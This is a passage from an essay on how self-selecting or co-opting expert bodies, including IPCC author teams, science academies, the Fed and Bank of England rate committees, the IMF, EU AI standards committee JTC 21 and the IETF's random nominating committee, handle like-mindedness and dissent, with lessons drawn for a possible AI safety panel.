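At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, governments and accredited organisations nominate experts, and a bureau elected by governments selects each report's authors. Authors therefore do not choose their successors, but critics still say that a narrow group writes the panel's reports on mitigation, which cover ways to limit climate change.

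In *Patterns of Authorship in the IPCC Working Group III Report*, Corbera, Calvet-Mir and colleagues (2016) traced the careers of the people who wrote the 2014 mitigation report. More than 230 authors from 58 countries contributed, but universities in the United States and Britain had trained a disproportionate number of them, including many from poorer countries. A small group of authors regularly wrote papers together. Economists, engineers and natural scientists dominated, and there were almost no scholars from the humanities. Corbera and colleagues concluded that recruiting from more countries may add fewer viewpoints than people expect.

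Hughes and Paterson (2017), who had also worked on that study, extended the argument in *Narrowing the Climate Field*. They used the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's idea of symbolic power, the ability to define a subject because others recognise one's authority. In their account, experts gain that authority through particular universities, institutes and research networks. That authority helps them become authors for the panel, which in turn adds to it. The panel's selectors can therefore keep drawing from the same group simply by looking for the best-known experts.

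Neither study shows that the authors' conclusions were wrong, or that the missing scholars would have changed them. But the shared methods do visibly affect the results. In *Betting on Negative Emissions*, Fuss and colleagues (2014) looked at 116 scenarios from the 2014 report that would probably keep warming below two degrees. In 101 of them, the world later removes more carbon dioxide from the air than it emits. Different teams produced these scenarios, but the results were far from independent, because most teams used models that find the cheapest path over the century, and such models readily postpone costs to later decades.

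The next mitigation report, in 2022, included a chapter on energy demand and the social side of mitigation, which had received much less attention before. This might be because the selectors responded to criticism, because research in that area had grown, or both. The panel widened its subject matter while still relying on recognised experts.

### More women, but also more views?

Self-selecting bodies don't always keep choosing people who resemble their members. *Gender Gaps at the Academies* (Card, DellaVigna and colleagues, 2023) studied elections to the National Academy of Sciences and the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, where existing members elect new ones. It compared women and men in psychology, mathematics and economics who had similar publications and citations.

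In the 1960s and 1970s, women were less likely to be elected to the academies than men with similar records. By the 1990s the difference had roughly disappeared, and it has since reversed, even though most of the members voting were men. Women are now between 3 and 15 times as likely to be elected as comparable men, depending on the academy and field. They made up about 40% of new members in the last three years of the study.

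*Gender Differences in Peer Recognition by Economists* (2022), an earlier study by the same four economists, helps explain how this can happen. It found a similar reversal at the Econometric Society, whose fellows elect new fellows. Since 2012 the society has told its nominating committee to look for highly qualified women, and the committee's nominees do better than average in the election. Changing who gets nominated therefore seems to have mattered, even though the fellows still did the voting.

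But the women who benefited were among the top 10% of authors by publications and citations. The society became more willing to elect women who excelled by its existing standards. An economist who rejects the field's usual methods, and so publishes elsewhere, would have gained little from the new policy, whether male or female. A self-selecting AI safety panel could likewise reach equal numbers of men and women by recruiting from the two or three laboratories where its current members trained.

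Demographic change can still bring in some new opinions. In *Are Disagreements among Male and Female Economists Marginal at Best?*, May, McGarvey and Whaples (2014) surveyed members of the American Economic Association who had doctorates from American universities. Men and women largely agreed about economic theory and methods, but women favoured government intervention and environmental protection more than men did. We would expect this if training shapes people's methods more than their values. If so, recruiting more women might change a panel's view of which risks are acceptable without changing what it counts as evidence.

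New committee members do not necessarily help others like themselves. In *Does the Gender Composition of Scientific Committees Matter?*, Bagues, Sylos-Labini and Zinovyeva (2017) studied about 100,000 applications for professorships in Italy and Spain, assessed by about 8,000 randomly selected evaluators. Having more women on a promotion committee did not increase the number or quality of the women who qualified.

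The individual votes available for Italy suggest why. Women on the committees were not significantly more favourable to female candidates than men were, and men became less favourable to female candidates once a woman had joined. The men may have felt less responsible for treating women fairly, or may have been reacting against the presence of a woman on the committee. It is unclear whether the same would happen with schools of thought, but a panel that gives one seat to a dissenter should not assume that its other members will judge the next dissenting candidate more generously.

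## What do central banks show?

Central banks are useful for studying the costs of like-mindedness because their committees publish forecasts that anyone can check a year or two later. Politicians fill most of the seats on the committees of the US Federal Reserve and the Bank of England, so neither committee is fully self-perpetuating. But the members tend to have learned the same kind of economics, many have spent years on the staff of a central bank or finance ministry, and insiders have some influence over who is considered. Both committees failed to foresee the 2008 financial crisis and the inflation of 2021–23, but so did most outside economists, which makes it hard to say how much the choice of members mattered.

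### Who picks the rate-setters?

The Federal Open Market Committee sets American interest rates, and the Monetary Policy Committee sets British ones.

| Committee | Voting members | Who chooses them |
|---|---|---|
| American | 7 governors of the Federal Reserve Board | The US president, with the Senate's consent |
| American | 5 presidents of regional Reserve Banks | Some of each bank's directors, with the governors' approval |
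| British | The governor and 3 deputy governors | The monarch, on the advice of the prime minister and the Chancellor (finance minister) |
| British | The Bank's chief economist | The Bank itself, after consulting the Chancellor |
| British | 4 external members | The Chancellor |

The American committee comes closest to co-optation in its five regional seats. Each of the twelve Reserve Banks has nine directors. According to the Boston Fed's *Board of Directors*, commercial banks elect three Class A directors to represent themselves and three Class B directors to represent the public. The governors in Washington appoint the three Class C directors, who also represent the public. Class A directors may not take part in choosing the Reserve Bank's president, as the Chicago Fed's *Director Classes* explains.

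To choose a Reserve Bank president, the Class B and Class C directors form a search committee and hire a firm to find candidates. They then send a list of finalists to the governors, who interview each one and must approve the final choice, according to the Federal Reserve (2016). The governors also appoint half of these directors. The new president then votes alongside the governors on interest rates, permanently in New York's case and in rotation elsewhere.

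Bankers' influence over the Reserve Banks, which is what people usually complain about, has shrunk by at least one measure. The Richmond Fed reports that the share of directors with formal ties to banking fell from 52% in 1920 to 36% in 2015. Hayes (2019), in *Insider Interest, Not Industry Influence*, is more worried about the system's own people. When the New York Fed needed a president in 2018, its directors published one update on the search and then chose John Williams, who already ran the Reserve Bank in San Francisco. Commentators called the process opaque, and outsiders had no way of telling whether Williams was the best candidate.

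In Britain, the suspicion falls on the Treasury (the finance ministry), which runs the search for most members. *Making an independent Bank of England work better* (2023), a report by the House of Lords Economic Affairs Committee, noted that three of the Bank's four deputy governors had worked at the Treasury, though one of the four posts is not a monetary policy role. The monetarist economist Tim Congdon told the inquiry that "friends are appointing each other". A former head of the Treasury replied, in effect, that when a country has two big economic institutions, people will naturally move between them. The chair of the Bank's board of directors said that the Bank had to work hard to find suitable candidates. If they are that scarce, a different appointing authority would have much the same people to choose from.

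### The IMF before the crash

The most thorough official inquiry into groupthink among economists concerns the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments and is supposed to warn them of trouble. In 2011 the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office tried to explain why the Fund had given no clear warning of the financial crisis. It interviewed officials from member countries and surveyed the Fund's staff. Co-optation can't explain the failure, because the IMF's managers hire its economists as any large employer would.

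Between 2004 and 2007, the Fund mostly told the world that large financial institutions were sound. The evaluators described its staff as a cohesive group of macroeconomists, who study whole economies rather than particular firms or markets. They believed that markets would keep banks in check and that rich countries were unlikely to have a crisis. They worried instead about a disorderly fall in the dollar. They had figures on rapid credit growth and on bank and household debt, but ignored or misread them. They also undervalued colleagues who specialised in finance and might have read the figures differently.

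The evaluators named several other causes, which call for different remedies. One was what they called intellectual capture, meaning that staff deferred to the American and British authorities out of awe, which can happen without any payment. Another was fear. Several senior staff members said that strong contrarian views could "ruin one's career", and staff saw that nobody was penalized for a conventional assessment that turned out wrong. A third was ignorance, because the economics profession had no good way of connecting finance with the rest of the economy. Hiring from a wider range of backgrounds might have reduced the cohesion, but it would have done little about the fear, since a banker or a historian can also see what happens to people who speak up. The evaluators acknowledged that their ranking of the causes was subjective.

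In August 2005 Raghuram Rajan, then the IMF's chief economist, gave one of the best-known warnings before the crisis. He told a gathering of central bankers that changes in finance had made a severe crisis more likely. The IMF still got the question wrong, even with a dissenter in one of its most senior posts. VoxEU also lists early warnings from Claudio Borio and William White, who worked for the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own. The candidate pool therefore included people who saw the danger.

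In their reply, the IMF's staff (2011) listed changes the Fund had made since the crisis, including a regular early-warning exercise, more research on the links between finance and the economy, and compulsory stability checks for countries with large financial sectors. These changes mostly require the same kind of economist to look in more places. If somebody already knows where the blind spot is, that may be an easier way to cover it than changing who gets hired.

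### Reading the Fed's transcripts

The Federal Reserve publishes word-for-word transcripts of its committee's meetings after five years, so researchers can see how members reasoned as the 2008 financial crisis approached. Fligstein, Brundage and Schultz (2017), in *Seeing Like the Fed*, argue that members interpreted events through macroeconomic theory, which made some facts easy to discuss and others hard to connect. The committee generally interpreted uncomfortable news in a positive way.

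An earlier version of the study, *Why the Federal Reserve Failed to See the Financial Crisis of 2008*, bases this conclusion on a close reading of the transcripts from 2000 to 2008 and on a topic model, a program that finds groups of words that tend to occur together. Macroeconomics dominated the conversation throughout. Members discussed house prices, risky mortgages and the securities that banks had built out of those mortgages as separate subjects, and never connected them to explain how falling house prices could bring down the financial system. On 16 September 2008, the day after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, the committee voted unanimously to leave interest rates unchanged.

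Golub, Kaya and Reay (2015), in *What Were They Thinking?*, put more weight on the Fed's confidence that it could clean up after a crisis rather than prevent one. They think the Fed's routines sustained this belief. If they are right, a newcomer with different ideas would have had to change the agenda as well as persuade the other members.

The transcripts record only one committee, so they can't tell us what a differently trained committee would have said. There is also some evidence that macroeconomics didn't blind everyone. A reader of the 2008 transcripts, writing for Equitable Growth, counted five people who broadly understood what was happening. They included Janet Yellen, a macroeconomist who was then president of the San Francisco Fed, and William Dudley, who ran the New York Fed's markets group and whose job involved watching traders. The chairman, Ben Bernanke, had made his academic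 name by showing how bank failures deepened the Great Depression, and it is hard to think of more relevant expertise. The Fed's trouble seems to have been more a failure to combine what several people knew than the lack of an expert, as in experiments where groups overlook facts that only one member knows.

### The inflation that was supposed to pass

The Bank of England cut its interest rate to 0.1% in March 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, and kept it there until December 2021. Over roughly that period, British inflation rose from 1.5% to 5.1%, against a target of 2%. It peaked at 11.1% in October 2022. For most of 2021 the Bank called the rise "transitory", a result of shortages that would ease by themselves, and no member of the Monetary Policy Committee voted to raise the rate until November.

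The House of Lords Economic Affairs Committee heard two explanations that involve like-mindedness. Some witnesses blamed the economic models that central banks share. In these models, inflation tends to return to its target because people expect it to, and banks and money hardly matter. Rajan said economists learn this view at university and take it into central banks. He suggested occasionally appointing a labour economist or a financial economist. The financial historian Edward Chancellor said it didn't matter where people came from if they all used the same model.

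Other witnesses thought the missing school of thought was monetarism, which holds that the amount of money in an economy drives its prices. Annual growth in Britain's broad money supply, which includes bank deposits, rose from 4.8% in January 2020 to 13.4% by the end of the year, but the Bank's regular reports on monetary policy did not discuss it until August 2022. Congdon put this down to groupthink. The governor, Andrew Bailey, answered that the Bank had looked at the money supply and decided that households and companies were saving the extra money, not spending it. Critics replied that people were bound to spend it once lockdowns ended. Bailey conceded that the reports could have said more.

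Several witnesses disagreed that the Bank had a problem. Ricardo Reis pointed to the committee's many split votes. Charles Goodhart, a former member, thought its range of views was wider than at almost any other central bank. The Lords committee still concluded that a lack of challenge had contributed to the error, and asked for an independent review of how the Treasury and the Bank make appointments.

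Bailey (2024) replied that the government was responsible for appointing nearly all members, that discussions were "open, frank and forensic", and that the votes showed plenty of dissent. In a debate that May, one peer called the reply dismissive and said that more intellectual diversity would surely have made the mistake less likely (Parallel Parliament, *Bank of England (Economic Affairs Committee Report)*, 2024). The reply does miss the point about dissent, because nine people who share a model can still vote differently on whether to raise rates by a quarter of a point. Split votes are therefore weak evidence that anybody questioned the model.

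### Would a more varied committee have done better?

Most forecasters outside the Bank of England also underestimated inflation. In February 2021, their average forecast was 1.9% for early 2022 and 1.8% for early 2023. Inflation was 7% in March 2022 and 10.1% a year later. The Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee made the same mistake. In December 2020, the highest forecast any participant submitted for inflation in 2021 was 2.3%, and the actual figure was above 5%. When a profession's errors are this closely correlated, adding more of its members to a committee provides very little new information, whoever chooses them. One economist in City A.M.'s *How to fix the Bank of England* also blamed groupthink across economics.

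Bernanke, who now sits on Anthropic's trust, came to a similar view when the Bank hired him to review its forecasting. His 2024 report found that the Bank's forecasts had deteriorated badly, but that other central banks and British forecasters had done about as poorly.

An average can hide a minority who got it right, and Congdon and some other monetarists warned early. If one of them had held one of the nine seats in 2020, he would have lost the votes eight to one, at least at first, but the Bank would have had to publish his objection and answer it. His dissent would probably have helped modestly. Even if it had brought the first rate rise forward by six months, inflation would still have gone well above target, because higher British interest rates could not have produced more natural gas or unblocked foreign ports.

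But critics of central banks have also raised false alarms. In November 2010, 23 economists, investors and commentators published an open letter to Bernanke warning that the Fed's bond purchases risked inflation. American inflation then stayed low for a decade. The signatories weren't all monetarists, and broad money, the indicator Congdon used, was growing slowly at the time. But a chancellor choosing a dissenter in 2015 couldn't have reliably known which of the people worried about inflation would be right in 2021. Since nobody can choose members for their views on a surprise that hasn't happened yet, the case for a varied committee has to rest on making many different errors less likely over a long period.

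### Why members disagree

Some of the variety of views on these committees comes from members' own experience. Martin Wolf of the Financial Times told the Lords inquiry he suspected that nobody at the Bank in 2020 had any experience of high inflation. Research on the Fed supports the idea that such experience matters. In *The Making of Hawks and Doves* (2021), Malmendier, Nagel and Yan estimated how much inflation each member of the American committee since 1951 would expect, based on the inflation they had lived through. Members with higher estimates voted for higher rates more often, gave tougher speeches and made higher inflation forecasts. An estimate just 0.1 percentage points higher made a dissent in favour of higher rates about a third more likely. Henry Wallich, who grew up in Germany during the hyperinflation of the 1920s, dissented 27 times, more than anyone else in the Fed's history.

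Committee members could therefore come from rival universities and still share a blind spot because they are all about the same age. AI safety is a young field, so its experts may have lived through much the same few years of AI progress.

In *Policy by Committee*, Laarits, Matthies and colleagues (2025) studied members' theories of the economy by using an AI model to extract their arguments from the transcripts of 365 Fed meetings between 1976 and 2019. They checked samples of the model's work against human readers. Members disagreed about, for instance, how strongly low unemployment pushes up prices, and tended to keep their beliefs for years. About 82% of their arguments cited information that was public or came from Fed staff, so they mostly disagreed about what shared facts meant. The person making the forecast accounted for 38% of the variation in forecasts of the following year's inflation.

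Committee members trained in the same discipline still disagreed persistently, and their disagreements affected policy. But the typical spread between their inflation forecasts was only around 0.3 percentage points, and the inflation surprise of 2021 was more than ten times as large. People who share a school of thought can argue vigorously with each other and still leave an important possibility outside the range of their views.

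Even a group of similar people can gain from working together, as Blinder and Morgan found in *Are Two Heads Better than One?* (2005). Princeton students played central banker, alone and in groups of five. They set interest rates in a simulated economy and tried to work out from noisy data when something had changed. Groups made better decisions than individuals and were no slower, whether they decided by majority or unanimously. The students shared a university and much of their education. However, the game's rules guaranteed that the answer lay in data they could all see, and they could tell from their score how they were doing.

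### Outsiders, insiders and dissent

The Bank of England's four external members, who usually come from universities or the financial industry, are the obvious place to look for independent views. Gerlach-Kristen's *Outsiders at the Bank of England's MPC* (2009) found that external members dissented more often than internal ones, and usually wanted lower rates. Appointing some members by a second route can therefore add a different tendency to a committee, but it may not be the one needed when conditions change unexpectedly. If external members had followed this habit in 2021, they would have argued for keeping rates low while inflation was rising.

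The first objection in 2021 came from an insider, Andy Haldane, the chief economist, who had spent more than thirty years at the Bank. In May and June he was the only member to vote for buying fewer bonds, which would have tightened policy without changing the interest rate. The Lords committee, which described the Bank as unanimous, counted only votes on the rate. In November two members voted to raise the rate. Michael Saunders was an external member, but Dave Ramsden was a deputy governor who had previously been the Treasury's chief economic adviser. The members' careers would have been a poor guide to who dissented. Haldane was also about to leave the Bank, which may have made it easier for him to disagree.

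The Fed also has two routes onto its policy committee, and members from each tend to dissent in opposite directions. According to Calomiris (2020), Reserve Bank presidents dissented 241 times between 1957 and 2013, 78% of the time for tighter policy. Governors dissented 208 times, but only 28% of the time for tighter policy. The difference is probably partly due to who picks them. It may also be due to where they work, since the presidents have their own research staffs and live among regional businesses and bankers.

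Between 1994 and 2013, the governors almost stopped dissenting in public, casting only 4 of the 76 dissenting votes. The appointment rule had not changed, so something else must explain the change. Calomiris thinks members now settle embarrassing disagreements before the meeting. Governors have begun to dissent again. In July 2025, two of them dissented in favor of a rate cut while the White House was pressing hard for lower rates.

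Publicity may have contributed to the silence. In late 1993, members discovered that the Fed had been keeping transcripts of their meetings, and the Fed then agreed to publish them after five years. Hansen, McMahon and Prat used this as a natural experiment in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (2018), comparing what members said before they knew about the transcripts with what they said afterwards. They also compared new members, who had more reason to build a reputation, with experienced ones.

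After the change, new members came better prepared to discuss the economy, covering more topics and using more figures. When the discussion turned to what to do about it, they became more cautious and conformed more. Hansen and colleagues measured influence by whether other members later took up a speaker's topics, and concluded that the benefits of better preparation outweighed the harm from conformity. But they were judging the quality of ordinary debate, and conformity could do more harm on a panel meant to hear unpopular warnings. A newly appointed dissenter would be likely to feel tempted to keep quiet on the record, so publishing the panel's evidence and written dissents, but not every remark, might be a better compromise.

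### When the data don't arrive

Central banks have a way to correct themselves that an AI safety panel may lack. New inflation figures come out every month, and the US Federal Reserve's committee normally meets eight times a year. Laarits and colleagues found that the committee shifts its decisions towards members whose forecasts fit the latest data. A minority view can therefore win without any new appointments. When a member's forecasts fitted the data one standard deviation better than average, his chance of dissenting fell by 3 to 6 percentage points, from a normal rate of about 7%, because the committee had moved closer to him.

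In their theoretical model, this improves decisions only if the members hold theories that capture different things, are willing to listen to each other, and have data good enough to tell the theories apart. If the data are too noisy, the committee may settle on a poor theory. A little stubbornness helps, because it stops members from abandoning a good theory after one month of unusual data.

Financial crises are a closer match for AI catastrophes than inflation is, because they are rare. In the years before 2008, each quiet month seemed to confirm that the system was safe, and no American official had been in office during the previous comparable collapse, in the 1930s. The Fed did learn from the crisis. *The Financial Instability* (Kanelis, Kranzmann and Siklos, 2025) used language models to track the mood of the Fed's minutes from 1993 to 2022, and found more concern about financial stability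 after the crash. But a panel that exists to prevent an AI catastrophe can't wait to learn from one.

Such a panel would still get some data, but more on some threat models than on others. Tests for deception or for help with making a pathogen yield results within weeks, whereas someone who fears a gradual handover to AI might wait ten years for conclusive data. A panel that rewarded recent accuracy, as the Fed's committee does, would listen to her less and less, simply because she makes few predictions that anyone can check before the next meeting.

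## What do standards bodies show?

A company can gain a lot of influence over a standards committee without controlling who joins it. Many of these committees are open to anybody with relevant knowledge, but the work takes years of staff time and travel, which large companies can pay for more easily than anyone else. Critics say large companies have gained influence this way on the European committee that writes AI standards. The trustees who oversee international accounting standards choose their own successors, but an outside body must approve their choices. The engineers who write the internet's standards leave part of the choice to a lottery.

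### How a standard gets written

A technical standard is an agreed specification, such as how much weight a ladder must bear or how a company should test its software. *Standards for Global Markets* (2010) distinguishes four ways of making one. A single public agency may have sole authority over a subject, or several agencies may each develop their own specification. Likewise, one private organisation may be the only one setting standards in a field, or several may compete.

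In the European Union, public and private bodies share the work of setting standards. The European Commission, the EU's executive, requests a standard to support a law. Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, whose members are national standards bodies, then produce it. Experts in a working group write a draft and try to reach consensus. The national bodies invite public comments on the draft, at a stage called the enquiry, and normally vote on the final text. Commission officials then check the standard against the law, as the Commission explained to the EU's Ombudsman in February 2026. If they approve it, the Commission publishes a reference to it, and companies that follow the standard count as complying with the law.

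Consensus in a standards body normally means that no important party keeps objecting, even if not everybody agrees. Somebody who dislikes a clause therefore has to object at meeting after meeting.

### Who can afford to keep objecting

Experts usually pay their own travel and hotel bills, and their organisations pay fees to a national standards body. *Bias baked in* (2025), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, describes the difficulties smaller participants face. Natalia Giorgi of the European Trade Union Confederation said that collecting feedback and attending the meetings was a full-time job. An expert from another non-profit waited nine months for access to the documents. An officer of one national AI committee said that about twenty people really followed the work and at most five wrote the standards.

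Large companies have other advantages. A company with offices in several countries can join several national bodies and send people to the European committee from each. One expert saw people from seven countries raise their hands and express very similar opinions, then learned that "they all have the same line manager". Their opinions amounted to one independent judgment but looked like agreement among seven countries. Companies also tend to have internal policies on the subject already, which they can offer as a first draft when nobody else has one.

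Many of these accounts come from anonymous critics. But the chair of the European AI committee, Sebastian Hallensleben, also said that large corporations typically have more resources than non-profits, even when the non-profits "mobilise everything they can".

Influence over standards depends on more than money. In *The New Global Rulers* (2011), the political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli argue that when a single private body sets standards for the whole world, the winners are those who hear about a proposal early and present a united position, and that their ability to do this depends on how well their country's own institutions fit the international body.

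The International Organization for Standardization accepts one member body per country. European countries mostly had one national body that gathered companies' views and passed them on to the international level. The United States had hundreds of standards organisations competing with each other, so American companies often heard about proposals late and disagreed among themselves. Büthe and Mattli surveyed companies on both sides of the Atlantic and found that European ones got their way more often, despite the size of the American economy. In accounting, American companies had the advantage, because the United States had one powerful standard-setter and Europe's arrangements were fragmented.

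A multinational with staff in seven delegations has both advantages Büthe and Mattli describe. It hears everything early, and its staff agree on a position before they arrive. Consumer groups and trade unions could copy some of this by agreeing on a common position before drafting starts, which would cost much less than sending as many people as the companies do.

### Accounting trustees with an outside veto

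The IFRS Foundation sets accounting standards for companies in most of the world outside the United States. Its 22 trustees appoint the members of the two boards that write the standards, much as the trustees at Anthropic choose directors who then oversee the company. Most of the seats are reserved for particular regions, according to the IFRS Foundation's *Call for nominations for Trustee positions* (2026), and a trustee can serve two terms of three years.

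The IFRS Foundation's trustees choose new trustees, but a Monitoring Board of public authorities that regulate capital markets must approve each one. The foundation's *Appointment process* sets out the steps. Every year the trustees' nominating committee proposes a procedure, which the Monitoring Board must also approve. The trustees advertise vacancies for at least four weeks and ask for names from groups including the Monitoring Board and former trustees. The nominating committee draws up a shortlist, gets the other trustees to agree to it, meets the candidates and recommends some. After an outside firm has checked their backgrounds, the trustees send their choices to the Monitoring Board, which interviews the candidates before it decides.

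Under this system, the trustees choose new trustees, but the Monitoring Board can veto their choices. The authorities on the Monitoring Board can't install their own staff, because their current employees are not eligible to become trustees. A trustee who wants a second term needs the support of the other trustees and then the Monitoring Board's approval. The Board approved second terms for three trustees in March 2026.

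The veto is better at preventing bad appointments than at preventing a narrow range of views. The Monitoring Board sees the chosen candidates at the end, so it can reject an unsuitable one, but it can't easily tell which good candidates the nominating committee left off the shortlist. It can suggest names at the start, but its members probably share many of the trustees' assumptions. Both groups think of accounts mainly as information for investors. Someone who thought accounts should serve a company's workers just as much might find no support in either group.

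Before the Monitoring Board was created in 2009, the trustees chose their own successors, but this did not protect them from political pressure. In October 2008, during the financial crisis, European governments wanted to let banks stop reporting some assets at their collapsed market prices. The accounting board changed the rule within days and skipped its usual public consultation. The governments had a strong threat because the EU could have stopped requiring that part of the standards.

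### Do members' backgrounds affect the standards?

Abigail Allen and Karthik Ramanna studied this question at the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which sets accounting standards in the United States. The trustees of a separate foundation appoint the board's members, who do not elect their own successors.

Accounting standards often involve a choice between reliability and relevance. Suppose a company bought a building in 1990 for $2 million and thinks it could now sell it for about $9 million. The old price is reliable, because anybody can look up the receipt. The new price, which accountants call fair value, is more relevant to an investor, but it is an estimate, and the company might be tempted to exaggerate it.

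*Towards an understanding of the role of standard setters in standard setting* (Allen and Ramanna, 2013) reports that board members who had worked in financial services were more likely to propose standards that increased relevance and reduced reliability, partly because they tended to propose fair-value methods. The paper found the opposite for members with ties to the Democratic Party, but only when the analysis left out whether members had worked in finance, so their politics may have mattered less than their careers.

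This did not require corruption. A former fund manager has spent years wishing that accounts showed current values, while an auditor is used to arguing with clients about optimistic estimates. A board made up only of fund managers or only of auditors would probably write different standards from a mixed one, and its members would think their choices were sensible.

The study can't show that replacing one member would have changed a particular standard, because few people have ever served on the board and nobody assigned them at random. The foundation may have appointed more people from finance at a time when fair value was becoming popular anyway. The study is good evidence that a committee's make-up and its output are correlated, but it doesn't concern self-selection.

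### Who writes Europe's AI standards?

In 2021 CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21. It writes standards that explain how companies selling "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or medical care, can comply with the EU's AI Act. Its experts join through national standards bodies, so it isn't self-perpetuating. It is separate from the EU's scientific panel on AI.

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members, so Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and found 143 people who said they were involved, or whose colleagues said so. Of these, 54 represented companies, 24 worked for consultancies, 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 came from civil society. Counting companies and consultancies together, it concluded that 55% of the members represented corporate interests. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four current employees among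 the 143, though more than half of the company representatives were from European firms.

The search missed a good part of the committee, since the Commission put the total at more than 200. A consultant looking for clients surely has more reason than a civil servant to mention the committee online, though Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to expect a bias in who does so.

In its first reply, the European Commission (2025) accepted that industry was in the majority and said that highly technical work needed industry's knowledge. A year later, it instead told the Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts together made up more than half of JTC 21, citing a questionnaire that the committee's own members had started in March 2025.

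Both counts could be roughly right, because the result depends heavily on how consultants are classified. In Corporate Europe Observatory's figures, companies alone account for 38% of the people it found, and only adding consultants makes this a majority. If many consultants described themselves as independent in the questionnaire, the same membership would show a majority from outside industry. Consultants don't have to declare publicly who pays them, so outsiders can't settle how to classify them. Neither count measures who writes the standards, which is probably more important.

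Civil society also has some power on the committee. A small-business organisation leads the working group for risk and quality management standards, and a consumer organisation has experts in every working group.

### A definition nobody had questioned

One dispute at JTC 21 shows how a shared assumption can survive in a like-minded group. According to an expert who sat on both JTC 21 and the international committee on AI standards, big technology companies pushed for Europe to reuse an international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, for quality management. A Microsoft employee had edited that standard, which treats risk as something that happens to an organisation, so a company could weigh a danger to the public against its own opportunities. The AI Act, by contrast, is about risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

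The expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that nobody on the international committee had challenged the definition. Several insiders described that committee as almost entirely made up of big technology companies. People who manage risk for a company would naturally define risk that way. The definition became a problem only when JTC 21 had to write standards to support a law. The argument delayed the work by over a year, and the Commission then ruled the international standard unsuitable.

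Industry therefore lost an important argument on a committee it supposedly dominates. The more varied membership probably helped, but so did the text of the law and the Commission's power to reject the result. A safety panel with no such text and nobody checking its conclusions would have had less reason to reconsider the definition.

### The fast track

By October 2025 the standards were badly late. CEN and CENELEC (2025) asked JTC 21 to form a small drafting group of "already-active experts" to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The two bodies also decided to skip the formal vote on a standard if the enquiry went well, and to leave any enquiry comments for the next version.

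MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025) reports that people leading work on several of the standards objected and asked for the consensus process back. It describes the experts in the drafting groups as handpicked. CEN and CENELEC replied that the measure was exceptional and temporary, that the working groups would still see and comment on each draft, and that the enquiry would stay open to everyone.

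This is the closest JTC 21 has come to co-optation. The people already active are the ones who could afford to take part, so a rule that looks like a simple test of commitment carries their advantage into the next stage. The decision may still have been right, because a standard that arrives years after the law also leaves the public unprotected, and slow procedures benefit anyone who would prefer no binding standard.

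CEN and CENELEC adopted their own quality management standard in July 2026, and it gained legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). In a 2026 summary, Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, still listed the risk management standard among 35 under development.

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 about the committee's secrecy and membership. On 25 November 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found no maladministration by the Commission. The Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) accepts that officials review the standards properly and are working to involve civil society more, but encourages the Commission to press the standards bodies to be more open.

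### Ten volunteers drawn by lot

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the standards that computers use to communicate, including those for email and web traffic. It has no formal membership, and anybody can join its mailing lists, but a steering group decides which proposals become standards. A second body, the Internet Architecture Board, looks after the internet's long-term design.

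The architecture board used to choose its own members in practice. In 1992 it backed a plan to base the internet's next addressing system on a rival technology, and many engineers were furious that a small group had decided this without them. The reforms that followed removed the leaders' power to choose who would lead. By 1994, according to BTW Media's *The NomCom lottery and the insider pool*, the rules described a nominating committee drawn at random from volunteers who regularly attended meetings.

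The current procedure is in a document by Kucherawy, Hinden and Livingood (2020), *IAB, IESG, IETF Trust, and IETF LLC Selection, Confirmation, and Recall Process*. Each year it works like this:

1. The president of the Internet Society, a non-profit that supports the IETF, appoints a chair, who doesn't vote on candidates.
2. The chair calls for volunteers and checks that they qualify. Sitting leaders may not volunteer.
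3. The chair publishes the list of volunteers and names a source of random numbers that doesn't exist yet, such as next week's lottery results.
4. A published formula turns those numbers into a ranking of the volunteers, which anyone can recalculate. The top ten get the seats, but the chair skips anybody whose employer already has two.
5. The ten collect nominations, ask the wider community about the candidates, interview them and choose one for each vacancy. They can't choose themselves.
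6. Another body confirms or rejects each choice. The architecture board does this for the steering group, and the Internet Society's trustees do it for the architecture board.

The process starts again the next year with a new draw, so a minority view is unlikely to be left out for long. If one volunteer in ten holds some unusual opinion, a committee of ten will have nobody who holds it about 35% of the time, but this will happen three years in a row only about 4% of the time. On a self-perpetuating committee, a view that is missing once is more likely to be missing the next time.

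The limit of two members per employer stops a large company from taking over the committee by putting forward many volunteers. Duke (2023), in *Nominating Committee Eligibility*, calculates the risk of a takeover with and without the limit. To take a simple case, without a limit, a company that supplied half of the volunteers would win six or more of the ten seats in about 38% of draws, and one that supplied a quarter would do so in about 2%. The risk has grown since online attendance began to count towards eligibility, because a company can now qualify its staff without sending them to meetings in person.

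However, the limit applies only to employers, so ten people from ten companies may still think alike. A company could also get around the limit by paying consultants who list their own firms as employers.

### Who volunteers?

BTW Media argues that the IETF has worked much harder on making the draw fair than on widening the pool of volunteers.

Volunteers qualify by attending three of the last five meetings, by having recently helped run a working group, or by having recently written at least two of the IETF's published documents. The IETF added the last two routes to let in people who contribute without attending many meetings. The *Second Report on the RFC 8989 Experiment* shows that these routes made little difference at first. The pool for 2022–23 more than doubled to a record 266 people, but only eight of them qualified solely through the new routes.

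Most people who attend three meetings in under two years have an employer who treats attendance as part of their job. Volunteering then means months of interviews, which are also unpaid. The lottery gives every volunteer an equal chance, but it doesn't help engineers whose employers won't give them time for this work.

The same is true of the leaders the ten volunteers choose. A seat on the steering group takes a large part of the working week, and the IETF pays no salary for it, so candidates usually need a company or university to support them. Even a perfectly representative nominating committee would therefore have to choose mostly from people with that support.

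Sitting leaders also keep some influence. They send non-voting representatives to the nominating committee's meetings, and the architecture board can reject candidates for the steering group. The representatives give the committee's ten randomly chosen members useful knowledge about the jobs, but that knowledge comes from the current office-holders.

### Matching the safeguard to the problem

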